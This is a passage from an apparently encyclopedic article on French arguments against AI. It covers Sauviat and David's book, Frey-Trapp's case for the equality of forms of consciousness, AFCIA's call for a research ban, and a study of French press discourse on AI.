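A bolder reply accepts the equivalence. AFT Technoprog has announced a café debate, *Café-Débat : L’être humain face aux nouvelles formes de conscience*, with Augustin Frey-Trapp, a secondary-school student who published a manifesto for equality between humans and AI in June 2025 and has since argued for the equality of all forms of consciousness. The invitation does not mean that the association agrees with him, but his position exposes a gap in Sauviat and David's argument. They fear that treating machines as equals reduces people to things without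 an inner life. Frey-Trapp would instead raise the status of machines by granting that some of them might have an inner life too. A conscious machine's thoughts would have a subject, so the charge of "thought without a subject" would not apply to it.

Sauviat and David could reply that nobody has shown that any machine is conscious, and that a program built to imitate people will seem conscious whether it is or not. This is a good reason to be cautious about Frey-Trapp's conclusion. It also means that Sauviat and David's premise that there is no subject in the machine is an assumption, though a common one.

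### From a ban to a debate?

The publisher's summary contains no call for a ban on AI research, which was AFCIA's whole purpose, though the final chapters could. The arguments against AI have changed more clearly. AFCIA warned of superhuman AI and a dire future for humanity, whereas the summary describes harms from systems already used in offices, courts and hospitals, which would not need to exceed human intelligence in general to cause them.

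Like the Hiatus coalition's case, the book's argument doesn't depend on when superhuman AI arrives. It also gives a reason, missing from AFCIA's two statements, for calling the research "illegitimate" as well as dangerous: it would be wrong to build machines on a false idea of what a person is. Because the book objects even to everyday uses of AI, its argument fits a ban on the whole field better than a ban on superhuman systems alone.

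A ban on research would still be an odd remedy for the harms in the summary, because it would not affect systems already in use. Rules on use would fit better, such as a right to a human judge or a requirement that doctors regularly work without AI to keep their skills. Sauviat and David may have proposed such rules or thought them too weak. A debate about where to allow AI would at least be a natural place to start, and the publisher describes Sauviat as campaigning for a debate.

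The book's sales and critical reception are unknown, as is how widely French readers took up that debate because of it. Its authors do seem to have been right that they were arguing against a dominant view. In *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground*, Tsimpoukis examined how the French press and users of X and Facebook discussed AI between 2012 and 2022, and found that technology companies and the government strongly influenced the discussion, though people with other views also took part.
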